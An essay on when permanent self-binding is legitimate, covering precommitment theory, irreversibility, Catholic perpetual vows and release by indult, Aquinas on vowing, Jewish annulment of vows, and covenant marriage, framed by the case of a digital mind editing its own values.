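# Choosing an irreversible change to one's own values: when permanent self-binding is legitimate

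## What self-binding is and what makes it irreversible

Self-binding, which economists usually call precommitment, means acting now to restrict or steer one's later actions because one expects to choose differently then. People bind themselves with vows and contracts, and sometimes with drugs or surgery. Most of these arrangements are small and temporary, but some last for life, and a few aim to shape what the person will want as well as what they will do.

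The standard example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He does beg, and the ropes hold him while he still wants to get free. Once the ship has passed the island, the crew can untie him.

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulation of a human brain or an AI. Such a mind might one day bind itself without ropes, by deleting its wish to go to the Sirens and any wish to have that wish back. A deliberate change to what someone wants or cares about is a value edit, and undoing it is a reversion. The edited mind would never ask for a reversion, so nobody would have to refuse it, as Ulysses' crew had to refuse him. When is making such a change permanent a legitimate use of one's autonomy,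 and when is it a trap?

### Why anyone would discard options

On the face of it, nobody should want fewer choices. In his chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster grants that this is right in most of everyday life, where people would rather have more money than less and rewards sooner than later. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou describes the puzzle as a dilemma in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Committing to an option looks redundant if one will prefer that option anyway, and irrational if one will not.

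Two economists published answers in 1956, in unrelated articles. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took the scene at the mast as his epigraph. He asked whether a person who draws up the best plan for spending a fixed stock of money over the coming years will keep to it, if everything turns out as expected and he stays free to reconsider. Strotz found that he generally will not. The person gives each future pleasure a weight that depends on how far away it is. As time passes, the distances shrink and the relative weights usually change, so the original plan is no longer best. The exception is when the weight falls by the same proportion with every year of delay, so that a pleasure *t* years off has the weight *k* to the power *t*, for some constant *k*. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same whether he judges it from 1956 or from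 1957. Strotz supposed that most people are born with a different pattern, one that overvalues whatever is close at hand, which economists now call present bias.

In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster gives the example of a patient deciding when to go to the dentist. The visit would cause 2.75 units of pain today, 5 tomorrow or 9 the day after, and the patient divides any pain *t* days away by 1 + *t*. Today, he weighs the three options at 2.75, 2.5 and 3, so tomorrow looks best. But when tomorrow comes, he will compare 5 with 4.5, put the visit off again and end up with the full 9.

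Strotz described two strategies for someone who foresees this. In consistent planning, he chooses the best plan among those he will actually follow, so the patient goes to the dentist today and suffers 2.75 units. In precommitment, the patient authorises the dentist to bill him double for a missed appointment. If he dislikes the extra charge by more than half a unit tomorrow, he will go then, as he wanted from the start. Strotz thought precommitment was always the preferred strategy when the future is certain. He thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will pay to keep options open as well as to close them.

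*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) approaches self-binding through conflicts between people. In one example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and it works only because another person can see the commitment and has to adjust to it.

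Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, argued that a smoker who hides his own cigarettes behaves like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco, in a continual contest for control. This applies the logic of bargaining to self-control, but it raises a difficulty that the house-buyer's bet did not. Nobody expects the buyer's bet to benefit the seller, who is a different person, whereas hiding the cigarettes is supposed to be good for the same man who hunts for them.

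### Four kinds of device

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) separated the reasons for precommitment from the devices for achieving it. The reasons include passion, a change in preferences, and inconsistency over time, as in the case of the dentist's patient. The devices remove options, attach penalties to them, delay them, or keep the person from knowing they exist. His later book, *Explaining Social Behavior*, lists five strategies: eliminating the tempting choice, penalising it, rewarding the better one, delaying delivery, and avoiding the cues that set off a craving. For questions of permanence, it is more useful to sort devices into four broader kinds, according to what obstructs the later self.

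The simplest kind of self-binding is removing options. Someone who has bought a wine that improves with age, and who knows he would open it too soon, can leave it with the seller so that there is no bottle in the house. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) reports Elster's formal definition of binding, which fits this kind exactly. On that definition, a person acts now so that he will later have only some of the options he would otherwise have had.

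Taken strictly, that definition excludes cases where a person makes the tempting option less attractive but keeps it available. For example, someone might agree to pay double for a missed dental appointment, or a smoker might carry no cigarettes so that he has to beg for each one. Elster's penalties and delays also belong here, as do his rewards for waiting, because giving in means losing the reward.

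Taking on an obligation works differently. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), a law review article, gives the example of promising to pick up a friend. You can then no longer spend the afternoon reading or staring at the wall, even if you later decide that you would prefer to. Nothing physically stops you, and the friend may be too polite to complain, but you would be doing wrong. Economists and social scientists tend to explain the force of obligations by the consequences of breaking them. Elster promised his students a draft chapter every week and said the promise worked because he would have faced mild ridicule for missing one. The economist David Laibson treats signing up to give a seminar as a way to get a deadline for the paper. But a person who was certain to escape all ridicule would still have broken her word, and some of the most serious commitments people make rest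 on the obligation to keep it.

In Verbeek's example, Ulysses is an office worker whose way home passes a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. Verbeek argues that taking another route would explain only why Ulysses *cannot* go in, while his decision to go home explains why he *should* not. Andreou goes further and suggests that people capable of being resolute may not need self-binding devices at all, except to make up for lapses. This is a fair objection to much burdensome self-binding, but resolve is less help to anyone who wants permanence, since on Verbeek's own account a plan is protected from reconsideration only until new information arrives.

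The remaining kind of self-binding changes the motive itself. A dieter can take a pill that dulls her craving for food. She then wants to eat less, without having locked the refrigerator or staked any money. A person whose jaws are wired shut is still hungry, though Elster mentions the two methods together. Avoiding cues falls somewhere between them. A diner who picks a restaurant without a dessert trolley may not crave dessert that evening, but she is still disposed to crave it.

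A changed motive does not necessarily last. If a dieter takes a pill that stops her enjoying food, the effect wears off, and she may miss enjoying her meals and want to stop taking it. A motive sustains itself only if it includes or produces a wish to keep it. Loyalty is often like this, since a loyal friend usually wants to stay loyal. Such motives are self-protective, and they matter a great deal to what "irreversible" means.

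### Three senses of "irreversible"

People call a step irreversible when nobody can physically undo it, even if the person who took it regrets it and has permission to reverse it. An army that has burned its bridge cannot march back over it, and a reader who has skipped to the end of a detective novel cannot unread the ending.

People also call a step irreversible when it is possible to undo it but nobody has permission to do so. In 1996 Missouri began a programme that let compulsive gamblers put themselves on a list banning them for life from the state's casino riverboats. A gambler on the list could still physically board a boat, but would face removal and a charge of criminal trespass, and would forfeit any winnings, as Elster recounts. Such a binding lacks a release, which is a recognised way for the bound person to free themselves or be freed by someone with the power to do so.

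Whether a binding can be released, and by whom, is often less clear than it first appears. In Schelling's example of the house-buyer's bet, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with no forfeit to collect. The bet has only moved the negotiation to another person. The harder that person is to reach, the closer the bet comes to being irrevocable. Schelling therefore suggested betting with several people at once, so that negotiating with all of them would cost too much.

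Self-binding can also fail because release is too easy. Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him, by force if necessary, out of druggists' shops where he could buy opium. When the man tried to stop him, Coleridge claimed there was an emergency, said his earlier instructions no longer counted, and threatened to sue for assault. Elster concludes that the helper must be independent of the person giving the instructions, and he thinks organisations do this better than hired men. His best example is a clinic in Denver for doctors addicted to cocaine. A doctor could leave a letter there confessing to drug use, which the clinic would send to the licensing board if a drug test came back positive. The doctor could get the letter back by submitting a notarised withdrawal and waiting two weeks. Many submitted a withdrawal, but all of them cancelled it before the two weeks ended. It seems that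 a delay can achieve much of what people expect from permanence, at least against cravings that come and go.

In a third sense of irreversibility, which the digital case makes prominent, nobody is left who wants to undo the change. This can be true even when reversion is easy and everyone would allow it. A mind with a self-protective motive might have the means to revert for a thousand years and never use them. Conversely, a person can regret an operation that no surgeon can reverse. Ulysses at the mast was in neither position. He wanted to be released and his crew could have untied him, but he had ordered them not to until they were past the island.

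Strotz remarked that people who join the army or marry in order to settle down can be expected to regret it later, "for otherwise precommitment would have had no purpose". A bound person's protest is therefore weak evidence that the binding was a mistake, because the binding was meant to withstand protest. A self-protective edit to someone's values would make them content whether or not it was wise, so their later contentment is weak evidence that it was.

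### Two readings of autonomy

Autonomy is governing one's own life by values one can recognise as one's own. This could mean having control at each moment, so that a person is autonomous to the extent that her actions depend on what she judges best at the time. It could also mean shaping one's life as a whole, which includes settling some matters in advance so that they stay settled.

*Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* finds both readings in the ordinary promise. By treating our promises as binding "we construct our own agency", but every promise also takes choices away. An employee who has agreed not to disparage her company may not share critical views she later comes to hold deeply about the place where she spends most of her time. She has lost control at that moment over something that matters to her, but over her whole life she has used a power that people without contracts lack.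 If courts released people from contracts whenever they changed their minds, everyone would lose that power.

Strotz encountered the same problem in economics, where the corresponding ideal is consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they choose. He asked about a man who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it: "At which date should sovereignty inhere in the maker?" He answered that the ideal has no meaning here, because the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals" and the notion of choice doesn't determine which of them should prevail. He compared them to a line of brothers, each of whom controls the family estate for a year and then dies. The oldest may well want to tie up the money permanently, and may have excellent reasons, but the younger brothers will have reasons of their own.

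That conclusion is probably too strong. A man's later self remembers making the trust and may have relied on it for years, unlike a younger brother whose oldest brother decided without him. Strotz also proposed a practical rule that would let people bind their future spending as long as the binding did not start for a couple of years. He argued that Mr Smith today is as well placed as anyone to weigh the interests of the Mr Smith of 1960 against those of the Mr Smith of 1970, because neither is close enough in time to bias him. The rule handles impatience well, but it doesn't help when the Mr Smith of 1970 has come to care about different things.

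Neither reading can fully replace the other. If only control at the moment counts, it is hard to see why anyone should keep a promise that has become unwelcome. Defenders of the whole-life reading must explain why the earlier self should do the shaping when the later self also has a life to shape. The two readings also diverge on which kinds of self-binding are objectionable. If control at the moment is what matters, the ropes are objectionable because they hold a man against his present will, but there is surprisingly little to object to in a self-protective edit, since the mind afterward does what it wants at every moment.

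### Three reasons to distrust a later self

In his essay *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc says he likes to ask his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer depends on what Ulysses expects to go wrong with himself.

A person who binds himself may expect a passing temptation. The dentist's patient and the man with the wine know what they want, but they will briefly want something else and would later regret giving in. Their judgement is the same before and after the episode, which is a good reason for others to side with it.

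Or he may expect his judgement to be impaired. Elster quotes the Stoic philosopher Seneca on people who know from experience that illness makes them unreasonable and leave orders not to obey them when they are ill. An observer can often check for the impairment without judging the request, because a man is feverish or drunk whatever he demands. Even so, the helper is in an awkward position. Mao Tse-tung had told his staff to ignore any order he gave after taking sleeping pills. One night, after taking the pills, he ordered an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted. Mao said they did and told the aide to hurry, and the invitation became the beginning of Chinese-American relations.

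The remaining possibility is a sane change of mind. Verbeek illustrates it with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive but sees slightly older boys become infatuated with them and predicts that he will too. Verbeek says Mark should not take steps now to prevent this, because he expects no failure of judgement. What is good for a boy of eleven is not always good for one of sixteen, and the older Mark will judge his own situation well. Verbeek's Ulysses is different because he suspects that, with his friends calling from the bar, he will misjudge what the evening is worth. Ulysses may be wrong about that, but Mark doesn't even suspect that his later judgement will be faulty, only that his later self will disagree with him.

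Temptation, sickness and a sane change of mind are hard to tell apart from the inside, and the person doing the binding has a stake in which label is used. Anyone who dreads a sane change of mind can describe it beforehand as temptation or sickness. The earlier self is also not always the clear-headed one. Elster notes that people sometimes bind themselves in the grip of a passion because they fear it will fade. After the Second World War, many Belgians remembered from the First that the will to punish collaborators severely gives way to indifference after a while, so they wanted the trials over quickly, while they were still angry.

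## Perpetual religious vows

Catholics who join a religious order as monks, nuns, friars or sisters eventually promise God that they will live in chastity, poverty and obedience until they die. They know at the time that their wishes may change. Nothing physically keeps them in the order afterwards. The vow binds them by creating an obligation, as an ordinary promise does, but it covers far more of their lives than most promises. The Church has had many centuries to work out who may take such a vow, how long they should wait first, and what to do about people who later want to leave.

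### The stages of profession

The rules are in the Code of Canon Law, the Church's general body of law. The Vatican's current text, which includes changes up to March 2026, sets out three stages.

A candidate first enters the novitiate, a probationary period in which she lives with the community without having taken vows. She must be at least seventeen. Superiors should admit her only if she has the health, character and maturity for the life, and they can ask experts to check. Her entry is invalid if she is married, if she already belongs to another order, or if someone used force, grave fear or deceit to make her enter or to make the superior admit her. The novitiate must include twelve months in the community and cannot last longer than two years, although a superior who has doubts can add up to six months. A novice can leave whenever she likes, and the order can send her away.

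She can next take temporary vows, provided she is at least eighteen. They last three to six years, and a superior can extend them to nine in total. She has the same obligations as the other members, but is free to leave when her vows expire. To leave earlier, she needs a grave reason and the permission of the head of the order. The order can also refuse to let her continue, but not because of an illness caused by its negligence or by her work for it. Awiti (2017), in a thesis on canon law, explains that formal training during these years for members who are not clergy dates only from the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s. The training is meant to give them the maturity that a permanent commitment requires.

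A woman taking perpetual vows must be at least twenty-one and have spent at least three years under temporary ones. She must again act without force, grave fear or deceit, and her superior must admit her freely. A woman who enters at seventeen can therefore bind herself for life about four years later, though a slow or hesitant candidate may take more than eleven years.

These rules deal well with passing enthusiasm. Elster's Belgians wanted quick trials because they expected their anger to fade, whereas the Code makes people wait long enough for religious fervour to fade if it is going to. The rules deal less well with the novitiate's own influence on the novice. Under canon 646, the novitiate is meant both to test her intention and suitability and to form her "mind and heart" in the spirit of the order. If she is content after a year, the life may have suited her from the start, or the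 year may have changed her until it did. An order would be pleased with either outcome, but only the first is good evidence that she chose well at seventeen. In the Church's favour, she is free to leave throughout the novitiate. Temporary vows then let her experience obedience and chastity, though not what it is like to have no end date.

### Leaving after perpetual vows

Someone in perpetual vows who wants to leave must ask for a formal permission called an indult, and should do so only for "the gravest of causes considered before the Lord". She sends her petition to the head of the order, who forwards it along with a personal opinion and that of the order's council. Only the Holy See can grant the indult if the order is under the Pope's authority, but a local bishop can also grant it if the order is under his.

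*The Gift of Fidelity, the Joy of Perseverance* (2020), from the Congregation for Institutes of Consecrated Life, the Vatican office that supervises religious orders, gives guidelines for handling a petition for release from perpetual vows. The head of the order must forward the petition even if he or she opposes it. Those who judge it consider the good of the order and of the Church as well as the good of the petitioner, so approval is not guaranteed.

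If the indult is granted, she can still refuse it when she receives it, and then it has no effect. Otherwise it frees her at once from her vows and from every duty that came with them. A priest must also find a bishop willing to take him on. A member who is unsure can ask for permission to live outside the community for up to five years while her vows remain in force. Even a complete departure isn't necessarily final, because the head of the order can readmit someone who left lawfully without making her repeat the novitiate.

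Some of the losses are harder to reverse. In orders whose way of life requires it, a member gives up all her property before taking perpetual vows, in a form that civil law will recognise as far as possible. If she leaves at fifty, she may regain her freedom to marry and own things without recovering the property she gave up or the years she spent in the order. She has no right to payment for her work there, although the order must treat her with fairness and charity.

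She can also force her own release by breaking her vows. If she leaves without permission, her superiors should look for her and help her return, but after twelve months of unlawful absence she counts as dismissed, once the Holy See or a bishop has confirmed it. She also counts as dismissed if she marries, even in a civil ceremony. A lawful dismissal ends the vows. People who leave this way cannot return without a second novitiate. But she cannot decide for herself that she may leave with a clear conscience, which is what matters to someone who takes the vow seriously.

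It is hard to know exactly how many people leave because different offices handle different cases, as José Rodríguez Carballo, then secretary of the Vatican office, explained in an address translated as *Archbishop Carballo on leaving* (2013). His office granted 11,805 dispensations from 2008 to 2012, a total that includes dismissals as well as requested departures. *Perché 3000 religiosi all'anno lasciano l'abito talare*, in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, gives a wider count of 13,123 for the same years, or about 2.5 people a year for every thousand in religious life. If that rate held steady for forty years, nearly one in ten would leave. Religious orders had 589,423 women at the end of 2023, 9,730 fewer than a year earlier, according to more recent Vatican statistics. Deaths and a shortage of recruits also contribute to that fall, so it doesn't measure how many women left.

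A low rate of departure might mean that most people are content, or that leaving is expensive and asking to leave feels shameful. The timing of departures is a little more informative. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana cites a 2005 study by the Franciscan Luis Oviedo, who found that most of those who had left in the previous fifteen years did so while still in temporary vows, which suggests that the trial period filters people. But he also found many departures within ten years of perpetual vows. According to ANSA's *Church haemorrhaging monks and nuns* (2017), Carballo told a Vatican newspaper that leavers were mostly between thirty and fifty, and that some said they had never felt a vocation.

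In a speech that the guidelines quote, Pope Francis distinguished two groups of people who leave. Some leave with integrity, he said, because they realize after serious reflection that they never had this calling. Others are no longer faithful, often only a few years after taking perpetual vows. This distinction between an initial mistake and a later change is sensible but difficult to apply from outside, and a person who wants to leave has an obvious reason to say she never had the calling.

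### Aquinas's defence of vowing

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas explained in his *Summa Theologiae* (*Question 88. Vows* in New Advent's English edition) why someone might promise to live a certain way for life instead of choosing it each day. He defined a vow as a promise to God, made after deliberation and with a settled purpose. It must concern a "better good", meaning something virtuous beyond what everyone has to do. Nobody can validly vow to do wrong, and it would be silly to vow to die or not to fly, since nobody has a choice about either.

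One of Aquinas's arguments treats the vow as a gift. A woman who fasts every Friday gives God each fast. If she vows to fast, she also gives up her power to do otherwise in future. Aquinas borrows a comparison from a work on the sayings of St Anselm, in which someone who gives a tree with its fruit gives more than someone who gives only the fruit. In the economists' case for self-binding, by contrast, Strotz's spender gives up options only because he cannot trust himself to keep to his plan. In Aquinas's argument, a woman with perfect self-control would still have a reason to vow, because the options are part of what she is giving. The argument works only if the recipient has some use for the gift, or at least welcomes it.

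Aquinas also answers the objection that a vow seems to take away liberty, which is among the greatest goods God has given people. He replies that being unable to sin does not make anyone less free. God and the blessed in heaven cannot will evil, and he regards both as free. A person who fixes her will on something good by a vow comes to resemble them. He distinguishes the necessity a vow creates, which comes from the will and steadies it, from coercion, which works against the will and makes an act involuntary. If someone who vowed to fast later finds it unpleasant but still means to keep her vow, he thinks her fast is worth more than the same fast without a vow.

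Aquinas therefore expects that some people will keep their vows while disliking what they have vowed to do. The vow governs conduct, so a person can still want other things and wonder whether she was right to take it. A nun may long for a family, doubt her calling and tell her superior so without breaking her vows. The Congregation for Institutes of Consecrated Life criticises religious communities' reluctance to discuss such difficulties. An order hopes that prayer and habit will strengthen her attachment to the life, but if they don't, her doubts remain as evidence that she can examine and present to the people who judge her petition. A pill or an edit that removed her doubts would also remove that evidence.

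The comparison with heaven is the weak point in the argument about freedom. In Aquinas's theology the blessed know what is good because they see God directly, whereas a woman of twenty-one has to guess, at least about whether this life is good for her. Firmness of will also strengthens bad choices as well as good ones, as Aquinas recognises when he says that obstinacy makes a sin worse. If she has fixed her will on a mistake, it is hard to see how being unable to correct it makes her freer. The argument shows at most that permanence does not reduce freedom when the thing chosen really is good.

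Aquinas considers the objection that a vow is dangerous because the person might break it. He replies that some acts are dangerous in themselves, like crossing a river by a tottering bridge, while others are dangerous only if the person fails, like riding a horse. He places vows in the second group. This is a fair answer about weakness of will, but a vow to do the wrong thing is dangerous even if the person keeps it.

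He can also say that the vower does not have to judge alone, because the Church restricts vows to things it teaches are good. This will satisfy a believer that chastity and obedience are worth choosing in general, but not that she should choose them herself. Anyone who doubts the Church's authority will still need a reason to trust its judgment about what is good.

Aquinas's best answer is that the Church can release people from their vows. A vow, he writes, is like a law that someone makes for herself, and laws are written for the majority of cases. In a particular case, keeping a vow may be harmful or useless, or may prevent something better, because the person who made it could not consider every circumstance. His example is the biblical general Jephthah, who vowed that if he won a battle, he would sacrifice whatever first came out of his house to meet him. His daughter came out first.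 Aquinas quotes the verdict that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it.

If people can be wrong about what their vows will require, then a lifelong vow is defensible partly because somebody can end it. Aquinas did not draw that conclusion for monks and nuns. He held that not even the Pope could release someone from the chastity promised in a solemn religious profession, because the profession consecrates a person as a blessing consecrates a chalice, and no churchman can undo a consecration while the consecrated person or thing exists. He complained that some jurists had "ignorantly" thought otherwise. The jurists' view prevailed in practice, and an indult under the current Code releases a person from all their vows, including chastity.

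### Whether a promise to oneself can bind

Aquinas held that a person who made a vow should not normally release herself from it. He thought that people easily misjudge matters that concern themselves, and that a Church superior decides in God's place. If the superior releases her without any apparent reason, she still sins by breaking the vow. Aquinas allowed a person to release herself if she had vowed something clearly unlawful and could not reach a superior.

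A more general reason for leaving release to others also applies outside religion. The philosopher Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, calls it the Release Argument. If people had duties to themselves, they could release themselves from them. But nobody can have a duty she can release herself from, so nobody has duties to herself. Thomas Hobbes made the point in the seventeenth century about a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him, writing that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." The philosopher Paul Schofield compares a person with a duty to herself to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs.

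A vow to God avoids the argument by giving someone else the claim, and with it the power to release the vower. This arrangement is slightly odd, because Aquinas also insists that God gains nothing from vows and that people make them for their own good. A spouse, by contrast, has needs and can suffer if the promise is broken. A nonbeliever will think that nobody holds the claim behind a religious vow, but the human part of the arrangement still works, since the nun has promised before a community and cannot overrule the people who judge her petition for release.

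Some philosophers reject the first step of the Release Argument and hold that people cannot waive their duties to themselves. That is plausible for basic self-respect, which nobody takes on by choice. But it does not show that a private promise could bind someone as a vow does, because the duties of a vow are chosen, and a woman who never entered a convent has not failed in self-respect.

Daniel Muñoz accepts that people can release themselves from duties to themselves, and concludes that these duties give them no reason to comply. He thinks this is harmless. Suppose he has promised to drive a friend home from the airport and knows the friend will release him if he asks. In his view, he still has a duty, but it gives him a reason only against failing to turn up without asking. Schaab objects that this view cannot account for self-blame. In one of Schaab's examples, a painter called Francis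 finishes his masterpiece, hears his contemptuous older brother ridicule it, and destroys it to win the brother's approval. Later he blames himself. If destroying the painting also released him from any duty to preserve it, and that duty never gave him a reason to comply, he has nothing to blame himself for.

Schofield's own solution divides the person across time. A man who would rather play video games than finish a paper may owe the work to himself two months later, when he will regret missing the deadline. He can't waive the duty now, because he does not yet have that later point of view. Schaab replies that by the time he does, it is too late for a waiver to matter. Treating later selves so much like other people would also rule out sensible trade-offs, such as agreeing to painful surgery next month to avoid greater suffering over the following years.

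For a religious vow, the duty would also have to run in the other direction. A nun of fifty who wants to leave would owe it to her twenty-one-year-old self to stay. Schaab points out that a past self could only have waived a duty before the person it binds existed. The older nun therefore could not be released, and her obligation would be stricter than any in the current Code. Nor is it clear why her younger self should have such a claim, since she knew less about religious life.

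Schaab argues instead that people can bind themselves in the present, because releasing oneself from a duty is harder than Schofield's handcuffs example suggests. Yuliya Kanygina has argued that such a release requires reflective endorsement. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a leading scientist who does so after carefully weighing the risk to her health against a possible breakthrough has released herself. Schaab adds that a duty can belong to one of the roles through which a person understands herself. If a man owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish his paper, his wish as a gamer to play video games cannot release him.

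This seems right as an account of how people resist temptation, since a promise to oneself can last through a bad week. But a perpetual vow is also supposed to last through a calm and considered change of mind, which on Kanygina's account releases a person from a promise to herself. On Schaab's account, a nun would have to release herself as a nun, and it is not obvious what still binds her if she has sincerely stopped thinking of herself as one. If an obligation is to last through that kind of change, probably only somebody else can have the power to release her.

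### Annulment of vows in Jewish law

Jewish law also requires other people to release someone from a vow, but it allows release much more readily. The Book of Numbers forbids a man who has made a vow to break his word. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic debate, interprets this to mean that he may not undo his own vow, but others may undo it for him. A single expert or a panel of three ordinary people can do so without permission from a higher authority.

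Their main method is to look for an "opening", a consequence the person did not consider. The Mishnah, a code of rabbinic law from about the year 200, tells of a man who vowed to take no benefit from his wife, which would have forced him to divorce her. Rabbi Akiva ruled that he must then pay her the full four hundred dinars due under their marriage contract, even if he had to sell the hair on his head. The man said he would not have made the vow if he had known this, and Akiva released him.

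In this kind of release, the sage is said to uproot the vow retroactively, so that it counts as never having bound the man, whereas a Catholic indult ends obligations that were real until that day. The difference comes from the reason for release. Akiva asked what the earlier self would have done with better information, and treated the vow as a mistake by that self's own standards, rather than siding with the later self against the earlier one. Later authorities also accept regret as a ground, but only if the person wishes he had never made the vow, not if he kept it gladly for years and would now like to stop.

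The obvious weakness is that almost anyone whose life has gone badly can say, and believe, that they would have chosen differently had they known. The rabbis disagreed about how far to allow this. In another case from the Mishnah, a man vows never to enter a certain house, and the house later becomes a synagogue. Rabbi Eliezer would let him use that as an opening. The majority would not, and later commentators explain that he could hardly have been expected to consider such an unlikely event, so his vow was not a mistake when he made it. On the majority's view, a person can plead consequences they could have foreseen when they made the vow, but not every unexpected one.

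This leniency goes with a low opinion of vowing. A saying in the Talmud compares making a vow to building a forbidden altar, and keeping it to offering a sacrifice there. Aquinas thought a good deed was better when done under a vow, so he had more reason to make release difficult. Each system also has a predictable weakness. A person who can choose his own panel of three may choose friends he can easily overrule, as Coleridge did the man he hired to keep him from opium, while a Church that is losing members has its own interest in refusing to release them.

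Both procedures start when the bound person asks for help. A nun must write a petition, and the man before Rabbi Akiva had to say that he would not have made his vow. Neither procedure would help someone whose vow had also removed the wish to ask.

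## Marriage vows and covenant marriage

When two people marry, each makes a promise to someone who will plan around it. A woman may leave her job to bring up the children, or pay her husband's way through medical school. Either choice can make sense if the marriage lasts, but if he leaves once he has qualified, she would have done better to look after her own career. A nun makes her vow to God, who does not rely on it in this way, since on Aquinas's view God gains nothing from it.

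Economists call what the wife has done a marriage-specific investment, because it loses much of its value outside the marriage. Lafortune and Low (2023) explain in *Collateralized Marriage* that the risk of divorce makes such investments more expensive. Couples then specialise less than would be best for them as a couple, and marriage becomes worth less to both. A jointly owned house can make up for some of this, because the marriage contract provides for dividing joint assets, so the spouse who gave up her earnings will leave with part of the house if they divorce.

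Permanence is easier to justify in a marriage vow than in private self-binding because a spouse relies on the vow. A man who agrees to pay double for a missed dental appointment wrongs nobody else if he later finds a good reason to stay at home. But a husband with an excellent reason for leaving may still owe something to a wife who gave up ten years of earnings because she trusted his promise. The promise also gives her assurance, which is worth having even if he would never have left.

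This justification has limits. The wife can release her husband from his promise, as the recipient of a promise normally can, so it needs to last only as long as she wants it to. He may also be able to compensate her for what she has lost. Contract law often lets someone break an agreement to take a better opportunity and pay damages, which lawyers call efficient breach. Brinig and Nock (2004), in *What Does Covenant Mean for Relationships?*, contrast this with a covenant, which involves permanence, unconditional love and the witness of God or at least of the wider community. Whether money is an adequate substitute probably depends on what she gave up, because lost wages are fairly easy to value but a lost chance to have children with someone else is not.

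### Commitment or signal

Couples can promise to stay together without legally marrying, so economists have asked what the legal contract adds. On one account, the contract is a commitment device. Divorce is expensive and slow, which keeps a couple together through bad periods and makes it safer for each to invest in the marriage. On a rival account, the contract is a signal. A man who expects to leave in a year would not marry, because he would then have to pay for a divorce, so his partner can take his willingness to marry as evidence that he is serious.

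Marriage has to stay difficult to leave if it is a commitment device, because the wife is still relying on that difficulty fifteen years later. If marriage is a signal, the difficulty has served its purpose by the end of the wedding, and an expensive ring might have worked as well.

Matouschek and Rasul (2008), in *The Economics of the Marriage Contract*, tested these accounts against a third, on which marriage brings some fixed benefit. They used the fact that American states adopted unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent, at different times. Under all three accounts, easier divorce should make couples who are already married more likely to divorce. The accounts differ over who marries afterwards. If marriage is a signal, easier divorce makes less serious people more willing to send it, so new marriages should be less stable. If marriage is a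 commitment device, easier divorce makes it less useful to couples who need help staying together. Some of them will not marry, so those who do should be better matched.

Matouschek and Rasul used individual marriage and divorce certificates to separate the effect on existing couples from the effect on who married. They concluded that commitment was the main reason couples entered the contract. This is good evidence about couples on average, though it is inferred from patterns in marriage and divorce rather than from couples' stated reasons. It also shows only that people valued some obstacle to leaving, and one that lasts two years might give them most of what they wanted.

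### Covenant marriage in three states

Louisiana began offering covenant marriage in 1997, which is harder to enter and to leave than an ordinary marriage. Arizona and Arkansas later did the same, and couples in all three states can choose either kind.

A couple who want a covenant marriage in Louisiana must first see a member of the clergy or a professional counsellor, who explains that the commitment is for life and on what grounds they could end it. They then sign a declaration stating that they have told each other everything that could adversely affect the decision to marry, and promising to seek counselling if the marriage runs into trouble. *Covenant Marriage Turns Five Years Old* (Nock, Sanchez and colleagues, 2003) reproduces the declaration in full. Couples who are already married can convert by a similar procedure.

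The disclosure clause is a sensible precaution. Rabbi Akiva released a man from his vow because the man had not known what it would cost him, and Louisiana tries to make sure couples learn the consequences of theirs before the wedding. But a counsellor's explanation of the grounds for divorce helps only if the couple listens. In the ABA Journal's *When does marriage become a legal trap?*, one woman recalls entering a covenant marriage because her husband thought it was the Christian thing to do. She says she was in "premarital bliss" and gave divorce no thought.

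Under the Louisiana statute, as FindLaw prints it, a spouse can get a divorce by proving that the other committed adultery, was sentenced to death or hard labour for a felony, abandoned the home for a year, or physically or sexually abused the spouse or a child. Either spouse can also get a divorce without proving fault once the couple have lived apart for two years. After a court-approved separation, the wait is one year, or eighteen months if they have minor children. The couple must have counselling before any divorce, except in cases of abuse.

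Arkansas has a similar list but leaves out abandonment, and its section on divorce, also on FindLaw, does not waive the counselling requirement in cases of abuse. The Arizona State Legislature's *25-903. Dissolution of a covenant marriage; grounds* has a longer list that includes emotional abuse and habitual abuse of drugs or alcohol. Both states also accept two years of living apart.

The declaration therefore describes a marriage for life, but the law imposes something closer to a two-year delay before divorce. How much this adds to the ordinary wait depends on the state. In Arkansas, eighteen months of separation can justify an ordinary divorce, according to Chambers' *Family Law 2026 Comparisons* (2026), so a covenant adds only six months for couples who use that ground. In Louisiana, the ordinary period is 180 or 365 days, according to Divorce.law. Arizona requires no period apart for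 an ordinary divorce, only a finding that the marriage is "irretrievably broken".

Arizona also lets covenant spouses divorce whenever both agree, but the Louisiana State Legislature's *Covenant marriage; intent; conditions to create* (1997) bars spouses from ending a covenant marriage by mutual consent. Louisiana's rule makes more sense if the couple owe the promise to their children, or to a community that wants marriages to last, as well as to each other. If the vow existed only to protect two people who rely on each other, neither would need protecting once both wanted to leave. Nock and colleagues concluded from newspaper reports and interviews with the law's sponsors that legislators did want to change how the public thinks about marriage and divorce.

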